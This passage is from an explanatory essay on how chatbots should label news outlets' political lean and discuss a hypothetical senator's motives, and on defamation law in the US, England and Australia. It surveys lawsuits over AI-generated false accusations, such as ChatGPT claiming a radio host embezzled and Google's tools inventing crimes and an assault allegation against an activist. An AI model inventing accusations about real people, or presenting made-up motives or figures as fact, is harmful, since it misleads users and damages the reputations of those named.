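
> Newsmax leans right. Media Bias Fact Check rated it Right in an October 2026 review, as did AllSides in a 2022 survey, and Ad Fontes Media currently rates it Strong Right. In Ad Fontes's recent sample, several news reports scored near the centre, while one opinion column scored far to the right. Media Bias Fact Check rates its factual reporting as Mixed, and Ad Fontes gives it 28 out of 64 for reliability, where scores below 24 generally indicate problems. These American ratings cover the whole site, so they don't show whether a particular article is accurate.

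The first sentence answers the question, so a user in a hurry can stop there. The rest lets the user check the answer and notice when it is out of date. It also makes the user less likely to mistake "right-wing" for "unreliable", an error the models seem to make.

The one-word answer "Right" would be accurate here, and acceptable for someone who asked for one word. One word is easier to defend for an outlet's lean than for Senator Vale's motive, because published ratings support the outlet's label. But the user couldn't tell whether the label came from a recent review or from a web page the model had partly memorized.

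A refusal, such as "I can't comment on the politics of news organisations", would be worse because it would withhold information that anyone can look up, though it might spare the developer a complaint.

When raters disagree, the label should be less definite. For example, Hernandes and Corsi reported in 2024 that Media Bias Fact Check rated The Economist as centrist, while AllSides and Ad Fontes placed it slightly to the left. GPT-4 labelled it centre-right because of its support for free markets, though its answer also mentioned some socially liberal positions. A chatbot could say that The Economist is "near the centre by American standards, with some raters placing it slightly left", and then give the current ratings and their dates. Saying only that raters disagree would leave out that all three raters put the magazine close to the middle.

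If the user asks about one article, the chatbot needs more than the outlet's label. AllSides also labels individual articles, according to *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), so the chatbot can check whether the article has a label. If it doesn't, the chatbot should read the article.

The longer answer has a risk of its own, because explanations can persuade people even when the label is doubtful. Wang and colleagues asked 124 people to classify news snippets, then showed them GPT's label with an explanation and let them answer again. People became more confident whether or not GPT's label matched the outlet's rating. The odds that they changed their answer were about three times higher with a detailed explanation than with a one-sentence one. (Nobody reconsidered a snippet without seeing GPT's answer, so some of the extra confidence may have come from taking a second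 look.)

GPT's explanations in that experiment were its own interpretations of the text. Ratings with a named source and a date are easier to check, though the study did not test whether readers would check them. The safest course is probably to keep the explanation short and leave out reasons the model made up to fit the label.

### When the basis is thin

The Harbour Ledger, the invented paper that reported Vale's donations, is a harder case, since a small local paper may have no published rating at all. Yang and Menczer found that larger models more often declined to rate unfamiliar sites, while smaller ones were more prone to errors, including rating sites they had failed to identify. Declining is the better habit, but a chatbot with web search can do more:

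> I found no published rating of the Harbour Ledger. I read twelve of its recent articles, mostly about schools, ferries and the council budget, and saw no consistent slant. That is too little evidence for a firm label. You can check its figures for Senator Vale's donations against the public records.

This answer doesn't call the paper "Center". That label should mean that someone has looked at enough of an outlet's work to place it near the middle. If a model also uses the label for outlets it has no information about, readers can't tell a centrist paper from an unknown one. The answer also doesn't infer a lean from the Ledger's mostly Democratic readers.

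A chatbot could assess such a newspaper more systematically by answering specific questions about it. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts based on professional fact-checkers' criteria, then combined the models' responses into a prediction. A user can inspect answers to such questions more easily than a single label. But if the model has neither read the newspaper nor learned anything about it, its answers will still be guesses.

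For foreign outlets, the chatbot also has to say which country's politics it is using as a reference. The models that Neves and colleagues tested rated the lean of German outlets with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with Media Bias Fact Check. But rank correlation measures only the order of the outlets, so a model could place every German newspaper one step too far left and still score a perfect 1. Media Bias Fact Check's scale is also mainly American, so even exact agreement with it would not show that a label made sense in Germany. All 20 outlets were prominent enough to appear in a German survey, so the results may not hold for small regional papers.

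If a chatbot finds only an American rating for a German newspaper, it could say, "Media Bias Fact Check rates it Left-Center on a scale designed mainly for the United States. I found no German rating, so I can't say with confidence where it stands in German politics."

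## When is a statement about a politician's motive defamatory?

Defamation law determines when a false statement that harms someone's reputation is unlawful. A newspaper has little basis for suing over the label "right-wing", because people can reasonably disagree about where the political centre lies. A statement that Senator Vale voted no for money is riskier, because it may accuse a named person of dishonesty or even a crime.

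The rules differ between countries and between American states. In *Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2026), the Delaware judge Sean Lugg applied California's rules. The person suing has to show that someone published a statement about them that was false, defamatory and unprivileged, and that naturally tended to injure them or caused a specific financial loss. Publication means communicating the statement to someone other than the person it is about, so a letter that only Vale reads doesn't count. A defamatory statement damages a reputation. The claim that Vale voted no to protect jobs may be false, but it does the senator's reputation little harm. Privilege protects statements made on certain occasions, such as testimony in court.

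A claim that Vale was bought would easily meet most of these conditions. Falsity is the difficult one, because a court must be able to decide whether the claim is false, and nobody has a record of Vale's motive.

### Fact and opinion

The main American ruling on fact and opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), arose from a brawl at a high-school wrestling match in Ohio in 1974. The brawl sent four visiting wrestlers to hospital. The state's athletic association held a hearing, censured the home team's coach, Michael Milkovich, and put the team on probation. Milkovich and the school superintendent testified at that hearing and again in court, where a judge overturned the probation. The next day the columnist Theodore Diadiun, who had attended both the match and the association's hearing, wrote that anyone who had been at the match "knows in his heart" that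 the two men had lied under oath.

Both men sued. The Ohio Supreme Court treated the column as fact in Milkovich's case. Two years later, it treated the same column as opinion in the superintendent's case, partly because the column had appeared on the sports page, where readers expect exaggeration.

In Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co., the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives opinions no separate exemption from defamation law. Chief Justice William Rehnquist gave the example "In my opinion John Jones is a liar." Someone who says this implies that they know facts showing that Jones told an untruth, and they can harm Jones as much as someone who simply calls him a liar. Even if the speaker gives those facts, the statement can still imply something false if the facts are wrong or incomplete, or if the speaker draws a mistaken conclusion from them.

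Other rules still protect many opinions. When a newspaper or broadcaster comments on a matter of public concern, it is liable only if the statement is provably false. Rehnquist wrote that saying Mayor Jones shows abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin would be protected, unlike calling him a liar. Courts also don't punish exaggeration that no reasonable reader would take literally. In an earlier case, a local paper reported that people had called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail", and the Court held that even a careless reader would not think they were accusing him of the crime.

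Diadiun's accusation was different because a court could compare what Milkovich told the association with what he later told the judge. The Supreme Court decided that a court could find out whether Milkovich had lied, and it let the lawsuit continue without deciding that question itself.

Adding "I think" to "Vale takes bribes" does not protect the statement, whereas "I think Vale's vote was a disgrace" is safe. "I think Vale voted no for the money" is harder to classify as fact or opinion. The money either motivated Vale or it didn't, but there are no transcripts to compare to find out which.

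### Guessing at motives from known facts

Three years later, in *Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf, Incorporated* (1993), Judge Richard Posner wrote a federal appeals court's opinion on a claim about motive in a private quarrel. In a history of black migration to the northern cities, the journalist Nicholas Lemann described how Luther Haynes left his wife, Ruby Daniels, for a neighbour. Daniels had eight children and was on public aid, while the neighbour had three children and a job. Lemann wrote that Haynes saw in the neighbour "the promise of an escape from the ghetto". Haynes sued, partly because he took this to mean he had left for financial reasons.

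Posner wrote that "anyone is entitled to speculate on a person's motives from the known facts" of that person's behaviour. Lemann described the two women's undisputed circumstances and drew a natural, though not inevitable, inference from them. He did not claim inside information.

This passage favors people who want to discuss Vale's motives, but it did not decide the case. Illinois law required proof of financial loss for most kinds of defamatory statement, and Haynes had not claimed any. Posner added only that the statement would "probably" have been protected as opinion anyway. Vale might not have to prove financial loss, because Illinois waived that requirement for accusations of crime or of misconduct in a job or office. Posner also cited Illinois rulings that had allowed lawsuits over claims that an employee had lied and that someone had paid off agents of foreign governments.

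Posner also claimed more than he needed to. He wrote that nobody could ever know Haynes's motives for sure, perhaps not even Haynes. But courts infer motives from evidence in other cases, including cases about why an official acted. The better reason for protecting Lemann is that readers could see the evidence for his inference. If Lemann had written that a friend of Haynes had told him the real reason, readers would have assumed that he knew more than they did, and a court could have asked whether the friend had said it.

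Haynes also objected to several factual details. Lemann had written that Haynes lost a job because of drinking. Haynes said that he was working as an armed guard when a supervisor found an unopened bottle of liquor in his pocket. Posner held that errors of this kind are not actionable if the gist of the account is true, and the undisputed facts about Haynes were worse, including that he had gone to jail for flouting court orders to support his children. Writing that drug makers gave Vale $410,000 instead of $400,000 would probably be safe for the same reason, but writing $4 million might not be. Posner also warned that a speaker can't excuse a false accusation by uncovering unrelated misconduct.

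### What a politician has to prove

Vale would face a further difficulty that Haynes did not, because Vale holds public office. In 1960 The New York Times printed an advertisement by civil rights supporters that contained several errors about events in Montgomery, Alabama. The advertisement didn't name L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner responsible for the police, but he sued and a jury awarded him $500,000. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It reasoned that if critics had to guarantee every fact, they would also keep quiet about things that were true.

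Since then, a public official has had to prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court extended the rule to other public figures in 1967. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases. Sullivan also lost because officials can't treat criticism of the government in general as an attack on themselves, so Vale probably couldn't win a suit over the sentence "The Senate is for sale."

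A speaker acts with actual malice if they know that what they are saying is false, or if they are reckless, meaning that they seriously doubt it but say it anyway. The term doesn't refer to hostility. A friend of Vale's who repeats an accusation for a fee, knowing that it is false, acts with actual malice, but a critic who hates Vale and honestly believes the accusation does not. Failing to check a story isn't reckless by itself, but deliberately avoiding the truth is.

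The speaker's own belief can therefore matter even when the statement is about someone else's thoughts. Rehnquist noted that "I think Jones lied" can be false in two ways, because Jones may not have lied and the speaker may not think he did. A campaign aide might privately tell a colleague that Vale has always hated price controls, then publicly say that donors dictated the vote. The private remark would help Vale prove actual malice.

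### Goldwater and the psychiatrists

Barry Goldwater met this standard when he sued over the 1964 survey of psychiatrists described earlier. *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* (Waterman, 1969), the appeals decision that upheld the verdict, describes in detail how the magazine *Fact* prepared the issue.

On 16 July 1964, just after Goldwater won the Republican nomination, Fact's publisher, Ralph Ginzburg, and an editor, Warren Boroson, decided to produce an issue about Goldwater's mind. That day, before doing any research, Boroson wrote to the union leader Walter Reuther that the article would trace Goldwater's belligerence to doubts about his masculinity. Boroson's draft compared Goldwater with the "authoritarian personality", a theoretical type. Ginzburg rewrote it to say that Goldwater was mentally ill with paranoia. No psychiatric expert reviewed this conclusion, and Ginzburg defended his competence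 by citing two college courses in psychology and his reading. He also wrote that Goldwater's aides had begun to realise how paranoid their candidate was, but under questioning he could not name an aide who had.

Meanwhile the magazine asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president. The covering letter invited them to consider whether he seemed "callous to the downtrodden and needy". It also told them that he had suffered two nervous breakdowns, which Ginzburg knew about only from two magazine articles by the same writer. The replies were:

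| Reply | Number | Share of those who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Not fit | 1,189 | 49% |
| Fit | 657 | 27% |
| Did not know enough to say | 571 | 24% |
| Total | 2,417 | 100% |

Fewer than 10% of the psychiatrists who received the question called Goldwater unfit, and 1,749 of the replies were unsigned. When editing the comments for publication, Ginzburg cut remarks that favoured Goldwater, merged letters and added sentences of his own, mostly without telling readers. He marked 31 anonymous letters "name withheld", as though their writers had signed them. He published the comments after reading a warning from the medical director of the American Psychiatric Association that the survey was invalid because none of the psychiatrists had made a thorough clinical examination.

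The jury awarded Goldwater one dollar in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages, of which Ginzburg owed $25,000 and the magazine $50,000. The appeals court upheld the award in 1969. Under New York law, a false claim that someone was mentally ill was defamatory without proof of financial loss. Goldwater's medical records and his doctor's testimony gave the jury grounds to find the claim false. To uphold the finding of actual malice, Waterman relied on the defendants' conduct as a whole. The charge was serious and the magazine had time to check it, but it ignored expert warnings and altered its evidence, apparently to fit a conclusion it had reached at the start. Quoting the psychiatrists did not protect Ginzburg either, because a publisher is responsible for repeating words that he knows are false or has obvious reason to doubt.

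The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1970. Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by William Douglas. He thought the Constitution gave everyone an unconditional right to print what they pleased about public affairs, and that the award would frighten critics of future candidates. He also took the single dollar of compensation as a sign that Goldwater had suffered little harm. But Black accepted that the jury was justified in finding reckless disregard of the truth, so he objected to the rule and not to how the jury had applied it. A magazine that asked a fair question and printed the answers accurately would have been much harder to sue successfully.

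The verdict punished the publishers, not the psychiatrists, but the psychiatrists' profession made its own rule, the Goldwater Rule described earlier. The rule is Section 7.3 of the American Psychiatric Association's ethics code, according to *Is the Goldwater Rule out of step with medical ethics*, a post from the ethics centre CERL. The association's *Opinions of the Ethics Committee on The Principles of Medical Ethics* (2025) confirms that the code binds all members. Psychiatrists may still explain mental illness to the public in general terms. The rule is stricter than defamation law in one respect, because it forbids diagnosis from a distance even if the diagnosis is honest and correct.

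Donald Trump's presidency has prolonged the dispute. In *A 60-year-old rule is keeping doctors from telling you*, Rozsa (2026) describes a letter in which three dozen health professionals, led by a psychiatrist, expressed alarm about Trump's public behaviour. In *Hate Trump all you want*, published the day before the midterm elections, Reddy (2026) argued in response to this kind of criticism that diagnosing a leader from a distance is bad science.

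When a user asks whether Vale is a narcissist, the legal position is also uncertain. As an insult, "narcissist" may be just a strong way of calling someone vain, but "Vale has narcissistic personality disorder" sounds like a statement of medical fact.

### An accusation of lying

The case Lugg decided in April 2026 concerned a phone call between Trump and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. They spoke for about 16 minutes late on 6 June 2025, California time, during unrest in Los Angeles. On 10 June a reporter asked Trump when they had last spoken, and he replied, "A day ago." Newsom wrote on X, "There was no call. Not even a voicemail."

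That evening the Fox News host Jesse Watters played a clip of Trump's answer without the words "a day ago". He told viewers that Trump's call log showed a conversation late on Friday night, and asked, "Why would Newsom lie and claim Trump never called him?" A caption read "Gavin Lied About Trump's Call". Newsom sued for $787 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Calif. Governor's Fox Defamation Suit Advances* (2026).

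Fox asked Lugg to dismiss the case, arguing that "lied" was substantially true because Newsom had flatly denied that there was a call. Newsom replied that he had denied only a call the day before, which was what the reporter had asked about. Lugg found that viewers could reasonably have understood Fox to mean that Newsom had lied about ever speaking to Trump. But Newsom had discussed the call on television before Trump's press conference, including in an interview that a local Fox affiliate broadcast.

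Fox also argued that Watters was giving an opinion, because he asked rhetorical questions on a talk show where audiences expect exaggeration. Lugg was not persuaded, because Fox had presented the caption as a "Fox News Alert" and a headline can imply a statement of fact. Fox also could not rely on having disclosed the basis of an opinion, because it had told viewers about the call log but cut Trump's words about timing. This reasoning resembles Rehnquist's warning about conclusions drawn from incomplete facts.

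Lugg listed circumstances from which a court may infer actual malice, including obvious reasons to doubt a source, reliance on a single unverified and anonymous source, a financial motive, departures from journalistic standards, a story decided in advance and a refusal to retract. Several of these would also fit Ginzburg's conduct. Newsom alleged that Fox wanted to harm him politically and had aired other false stories about him.

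The ruling does not establish that Fox defamed anyone. At this stage, Lugg had to assume that Newsom's factual allegations were true and ask only whether it was "reasonably conceivable" that he could win. That is a low standard. To win, Newsom will have to prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence. In July 2025 Watters apologised on air and said that Newsom "wasn't lying", though he also called him confusing and unclear. The caption this time was "Gavin Didn't Lie, He Was Just Sloppy". Lugg postponed deciding whether this was a full retraction. In August 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal (*Fox News Network, LLC v. Newsom*, 2026), so the case continues.

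Accusations of lying and claims about motive both concern what someone was thinking, but a court can test an accusation of lying more easily because it can compare a statement with the facts. Calling money Vale's "real" reason usually implies that the stated reason was a lie, so the word "real" adds legal risk.

### England and Australia

English law requires more proof from the speaker. A defendant who relies on the truth of a statement must prove that it was substantially true, and a politician doesn't have to prove actual malice. The *Defamation Act 2013* provides a defence of honest opinion if the defendant shows that the statement was an opinion, that it indicated its basis at least in general terms, and that an honest person could have held the opinion based on facts that existed at the time. The defence fails if the defendant did not hold the opinion. According to the *Defamation Act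 2013 Explanatory Notes*, this defence replaced the older defence of fair comment and dropped the requirement that the opinion concern a matter of public interest.

English courts used to be stricter about accusations of bad motive. In *Campbell v Spottiswoode* (1863), a reviewer had written that a religious newspaper's editor was promoting Christian missions to China to sell more copies. The jury found that the reviewer believed this, but the court held that honest belief was no defence. Later judges often took the rule to be that an accusation of corrupt or dishonourable motives had to be a reasonable inference from the facts, not just an honest one. In 2001 a judge rejected this test in the businessman Richard Branson's case against a writer who had questioned his motives in bidding to run the National Lottery. The Defamation Act 2013 has no separate test for motives either.

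The difference would matter in Vale's case. The invented figures used earlier gave about a 10% chance that the donations were decisive, so a critic who called them decisive would have struggled to show that the facts warranted the accusation. The same critic might succeed under the Act, because honest people often draw conclusions that are too strong for the evidence.

The critic would still have to indicate a basis. Preston (2024) explains in *When can a libel be defended as honest opinion* that an English court may treat a remark as fact if it implies that someone has done something without indicating what. The final test is how an ordinary reasonable reader would understand the remark. "Vale is corrupt", on its own, could therefore count as a statement of fact.

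Australian law also places a heavier burden on speakers than American law. In 1997 Australia's highest court declined to adopt the actual malice rule. The court instead created a defence for political discussion that requires a publisher who gets a fact wrong to show that it acted reasonably. This usually means that the publisher had grounds for the claim, checked it and asked the politician for a response. The Australian defence of honest opinion also still applies only to opinions on matters of public interest.

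A 2015 case resembles Vale's. Fairfax newspapers had reported, under the headline "Treasurer for Sale", that donors to a fundraising body could get access to Joe Hockey, the Australian treasurer. The judge held that the full articles did not accuse Hockey of corruption, but awarded him A$200,000 for a promotional poster and two tweets, which showed the headline's words without the explanation. An American court might have treated "for sale" as exaggeration, like "blackmail".

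### Five sentences about Senator Vale

These sentences are ordered from safest to riskiest. The explanations are mostly based on American law, under which Vale would have to prove actual malice to win a defamation suit over any of them.

1. **"Vale received $400,000 from drug makers and voted against the drug-price bill."** Both facts are true, and anyone can check them. Putting them side by side hints that they are connected, so a careful speaker would add that Vale opposed price controls before receiving any donations.

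2. **"The donations may have influenced Vale, although Vale opposed price controls for years before the first one."** This raises a discreditable motive, but as a possibility, and it includes the best evidence against it. Readers can judge the inference for themselves, as Lemann's readers could. Vale would also find it very hard to prove that the donations could not have had any influence.

3. **"I think Vale voted no for the money."** The speaker now asserts a motive. If the donations, the jobs and the earlier opposition appear alongside it, this is still an inference from known facts. Without them, a reader may suppose that the speaker knows something more, such as a private conversation with a donor. The one-word answer "Money" has the same problem.

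4. **"Vale lied about the reason for the vote."** This accuses Vale of deliberate deceit, as Diadiun and Fox accused Milkovich and Newsom. A court could test it against private messages or remarks to colleagues. The donations are poor support for it, because a senator can take money from drug makers and sincerely believe that price controls would delay new medicines.

5. **"Vale took a bribe to vote no."** Bribery is a crime, and the sentence describes a particular event, in which Vale accepted something in return for the vote. A speaker who knew only about lawful donations would have no evidence of such an exchange, which would help Vale to show recklessness. Even the invented memo might not be enough. It made it about 82% likely that the donations were decisive, but money can decide a vote without any agreement between the senator and the donor.

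Rewording the accusation of bribery would not make it much safer. "In my opinion, Vale took a bribe" does not protect the speaker, for the reason Rehnquist gave. "People say that Vale took a bribe" repeats the accusation, and a speaker who had obvious reasons to doubt it would still be responsible. "Why did Vale take a bribe?" assumes the crime, and Lugg's ruling suggests that phrasing the accusation as a question may not protect the speaker.

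## Who is liable when a chatbot makes the statement?

If a columnist writes that Senator Vale took a bribe, Vale can sue the columnist and the newspaper. If a chatbot writes it in reply to a user, nobody chose the words, but Vale could still sue a user who passed the answer on. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of the cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says that people who republish a chatbot's falsehoods can be liable, and that the chat may show whether they had reason to doubt the answer. It is less clear when Vale could sue the company that runs the chatbot.

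By June 2026, people had filed nine such claims against AI companies in American courts, according to *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Of the American cases below, only Walters has produced a judgment on the merits.

| Case | What the AI wrote | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Battle v. Microsoft | An aerospace educator was a convicted terrorist | Court ordered arbitration, October 2024 |
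| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist joined the Capitol riot and denied the Holocaust | Settlement, August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A state attorney general had sued a solar company | Return to state court, January 2026 |
| Grybniak v. Google and v. X | A court had found a businessman responsible for fraud | New suits, reported June 2026 |
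| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | A former FBI operative was serving a life sentence | Amended complaint, October 2026 |

### A radio host and an activist

Mark Walters hosts syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money, although he had no part in the suit. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

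Walters sued OpenAI. Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ruled for the company for three independent reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. She found that the answer had no defamatory meaning for a reader in Riehl's position, that OpenAI was not at fault, and that Walters could not recover damages.

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, has a much longer list of complaints. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court sets out Starbuck's allegations. In December 2023, he learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee tried to help him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had failed and resigned. Starbuck also sent Google notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached its legal department.

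The suit covers 22 answers that Google's AI tools gave between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The answers included claims that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Some mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not argue that any of this is true.

On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case, applying the same low standard that Lugg applied to Newsom's suit against Fox. Starbuck's allegations only had to make success possible, which is less than federal courts require. The ruling lets Starbuck seek evidence from Google, but it doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

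### Is the answer a statement of fact?

AI companies argue that a reasonable user doesn't treat a chatbot's answer as an assertion of fact, because everyone knows that chatbots make things up. Cason accepted a narrow version of this argument, concluding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have checked the answer before believing it. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the document he asked about, and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. Riehl also had a copy of the real complaint and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses".

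Few people who ask about Senator Vale will be as well prepared as Riehl was. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google over an AI Overview, a summary shown above search results. The Overview said that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company, and it cited sources for the claim. According to the complaint, none of those sources contained it. Still, a reader who saw the links would have had more reason to believe the claim than Riehl had to believe what the chatbot told him.

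Cason also counted it against Walters that Riehl had not believed the answer. Adams held that this would not defeat a claim in Delaware, where the plaintiff need only show that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory. Adams did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that it can.

### Who publishes it?

OpenAI argued early in the Walters case that ChatGPT's output is not publication. The court let the case proceed without explaining why, and the final judgment rested on other grounds. A company can argue that the user started the exchange and that none of its staff saw the answer. A plaintiff can reply that the company's software composed the words and delivered them to someone other than the person they describe. If the law treats the company as the speaker, delivery to one such reader is enough to count as publication.

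Even then, a plaintiff like Vale has to find that reader, since answers that only Vale has seen don't count. This is harder than with a newspaper, which prints the same accusation in every copy, because chats are private and the answers vary.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 answers. Adams relied partly on two people who had approached Starbuck to ask about, or repeat, statements they had received from Google's AI. Starbuck also alleged that his children and colleagues had received the statements, and that Google's AI had produced an answer saying it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a tool he accused of constantly producing falsehoods. Adams replied that the figure might be right, which was enough for now.

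The figure is poor evidence because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of what it told other users, so it may have invented the figure as well. Adams acknowledged that Starbuck might have trouble proving publication later.

### Whose state of mind counts?

Vale, Walters and Starbuck are all public figures, so they have to prove actual malice, which depends on what the speaker knew or seriously doubted. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains that the relevant knowledge is Google's, not the AI's. More specifically, according to Adams, Starbuck will have to show actual malice by the people at Google responsible for the publication. At a newspaper those people are usually the writer and the editor, but nobody at Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

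Plaintiffs have therefore tried to rely on what a company's staff knew beforehand. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing ChatGPT knowing it would sometimes invent things. Judge Cason rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it was. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce such errors as industry-leading, and Walters called no one to dispute this. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes a drawback of judging care by industry practice: a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard it has to meet.

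A warning about a specific falsehood is stronger evidence of fault. Courts usually assess fault at the time of publication, so a company's failure to correct an old answer proves little about what it knew when the chatbot gave that answer. But if the chatbot repeats the claim to someone else after the warning, the company can no longer say it was unaware of the problem.

All 22 answers in Starbuck's suit came after his notices to Google. Adams had not seen the notices but thought it possible that they identified the same 22 statements and reached people who could have acted. This reading is generous, because Google could not have learned from a notice about the Capitol riot, for example, that its AI would invent a shooting two months later. Starbuck had made a similar argument about notice in his suit against Meta, but the case settled before any court ruled on it. Meta reportedly agreed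 to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

James Keene's case may test the argument better, because he alleges that Google repeated a falsehood after he had reported it. Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to his complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he told Google in May 2025 that its AI Overviews wrongly described him as serving a life sentence, and Google privately apologised. In June 2026 an Overview allegedly repeated the claim and added the town where he was supposedly in prison. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

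Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike (Calvert, 2026, *Defamation by AI Hallucination*). Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before either side had gathered evidence. The supposed admission is itself a chatbot's claim about the executives' hidden motive. Without documents or testimony from Google, it deserves no more trust than the same chatbot's explanation of Vale's vote.

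### Do disclaimers help?

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Google argues that readers who have seen its notices won't take an answer as fact, and that a company isn't acting with actual malice if it warns its users.

The first argument resembles the claim Rehnquist rejected, that "in my opinion" turns an accusation into an opinion. Readers can't tell from a notice under every answer which answers are wrong. Companies also promote the same products as capable research assistants, which contradicts the notice by encouraging users to rely on them. As noted on Goldman's blog, these suits would be pointless if a general notice were a complete defence.

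No ruling has gone that far yet. Cason gave weight to OpenAI's general warnings, but alongside ChatGPT's specific warning that it could not open the document. Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers yet because nothing in the record showed their wording or who had seen them. In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, the judge in Keene's case, treated whether a disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact and let part of the suit proceed.

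A specific warning, such as "I could not find the donation records, so I can't confirm this figure," is likely to protect a company better than a general one. The reader learns which claim to doubt, and the answer is more accurate.

### What harm does a plaintiff have to show?

Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

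Starbuck alleges emotional distress, including fear that someone will attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, requires him to allege real injury. Adams found that distress was enough under Tennessee law and that Google had not challenged the claim under Delaware law, so there was no need to choose between the two states' laws.

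Wolf River has the strongest evidence of harm. It identifies customers who cancelled after reading Google's summaries, including one with a contract worth $150,000, and estimates its total losses at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) adds that Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure. If it is not one, it will generally have to prove only negligence. A senator such as Vale, however, would have to prove actual malice and could rarely show that a particular voter or donor left because of a chatbot.

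### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user writes on Facebook that Vale took a bribe, Vale can sue the user but not Facebook. The protection does not cover information that the service itself is responsible for creating or developing, even in part.

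Defenders of immunity compare an AI system to a neutral tool that passes on other people's material. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling that Twitter was not liable for recommending Islamic State content, although that ruling interpreted an anti-terrorism law, not Section 230. Defenders also argue that a model only rearranges text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* responds with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and are still liable for what they say. The argument is weakest when the chatbot produces a false claim that had not appeared anywhere before.

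Older cases about websites give the critics some support. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) describes a federal appeals ruling that Section 230 did not bar claims against a company that allegedly introduced errors into public records it processed. A chatbot that reads a list of lawful donations to Vale and reports a bribe has done something similar.

Two rulings from March 2026 show how a court might distinguish between generating content and promoting it. A federal judge in California issued both on the same day, in cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In Bouck v. Meta, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had generated text and images for the advertisements, and the judge refused to apply Section 230. In Suddeth v. Meta, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had promoted advertisements that the fraudsters had made,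 and the judge applied Section 230. Meta still won Bouck in June, on securities law grounds.

*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), also on Goldman's blog, suggests that the Bouck ruling could be read to mean that Section 230 may protect a model's output when the model copies existing material word for word, but not when it produces something new. On that reading, a chatbot that quotes a columnist's accusation against Vale might be protected, while one that summarises ten columns in its own words would not be.

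The wording of Section 230 favours the plaintiffs, but it is still unsettled whether the law protects AI companies when a chatbot's own answers are defamatory. Section 230 is not among Cason's reported reasons and does not appear in Adams's opinion. A lawyer told Fortune (2025) that courts would probably extend the protection as far as they could. Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would have denied it to AI companies.

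### Politicians who complained

Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, was among the first people to threaten a suit over ChatGPT. Hood had once worked for a banknote printer and had reported that it bribed foreign officials. ChatGPT said he was one of the culprits and had gone to prison. His lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023, but he later dropped the matter without suing. Australian law would have suited him better than American law because he would not have had to prove actual malice.

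In October 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a model the company offers mainly to developers. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma invented an allegation involving a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign. Her first campaign for the state senate was in 1998, and the links Gemma supplied did not support the story. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never intended consumers to use the model for factual questions. Blackburn called the answer defamation but did not sue, and few private citizens could get such a quick response with a letter.

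### German injunctions and data-protection complaints

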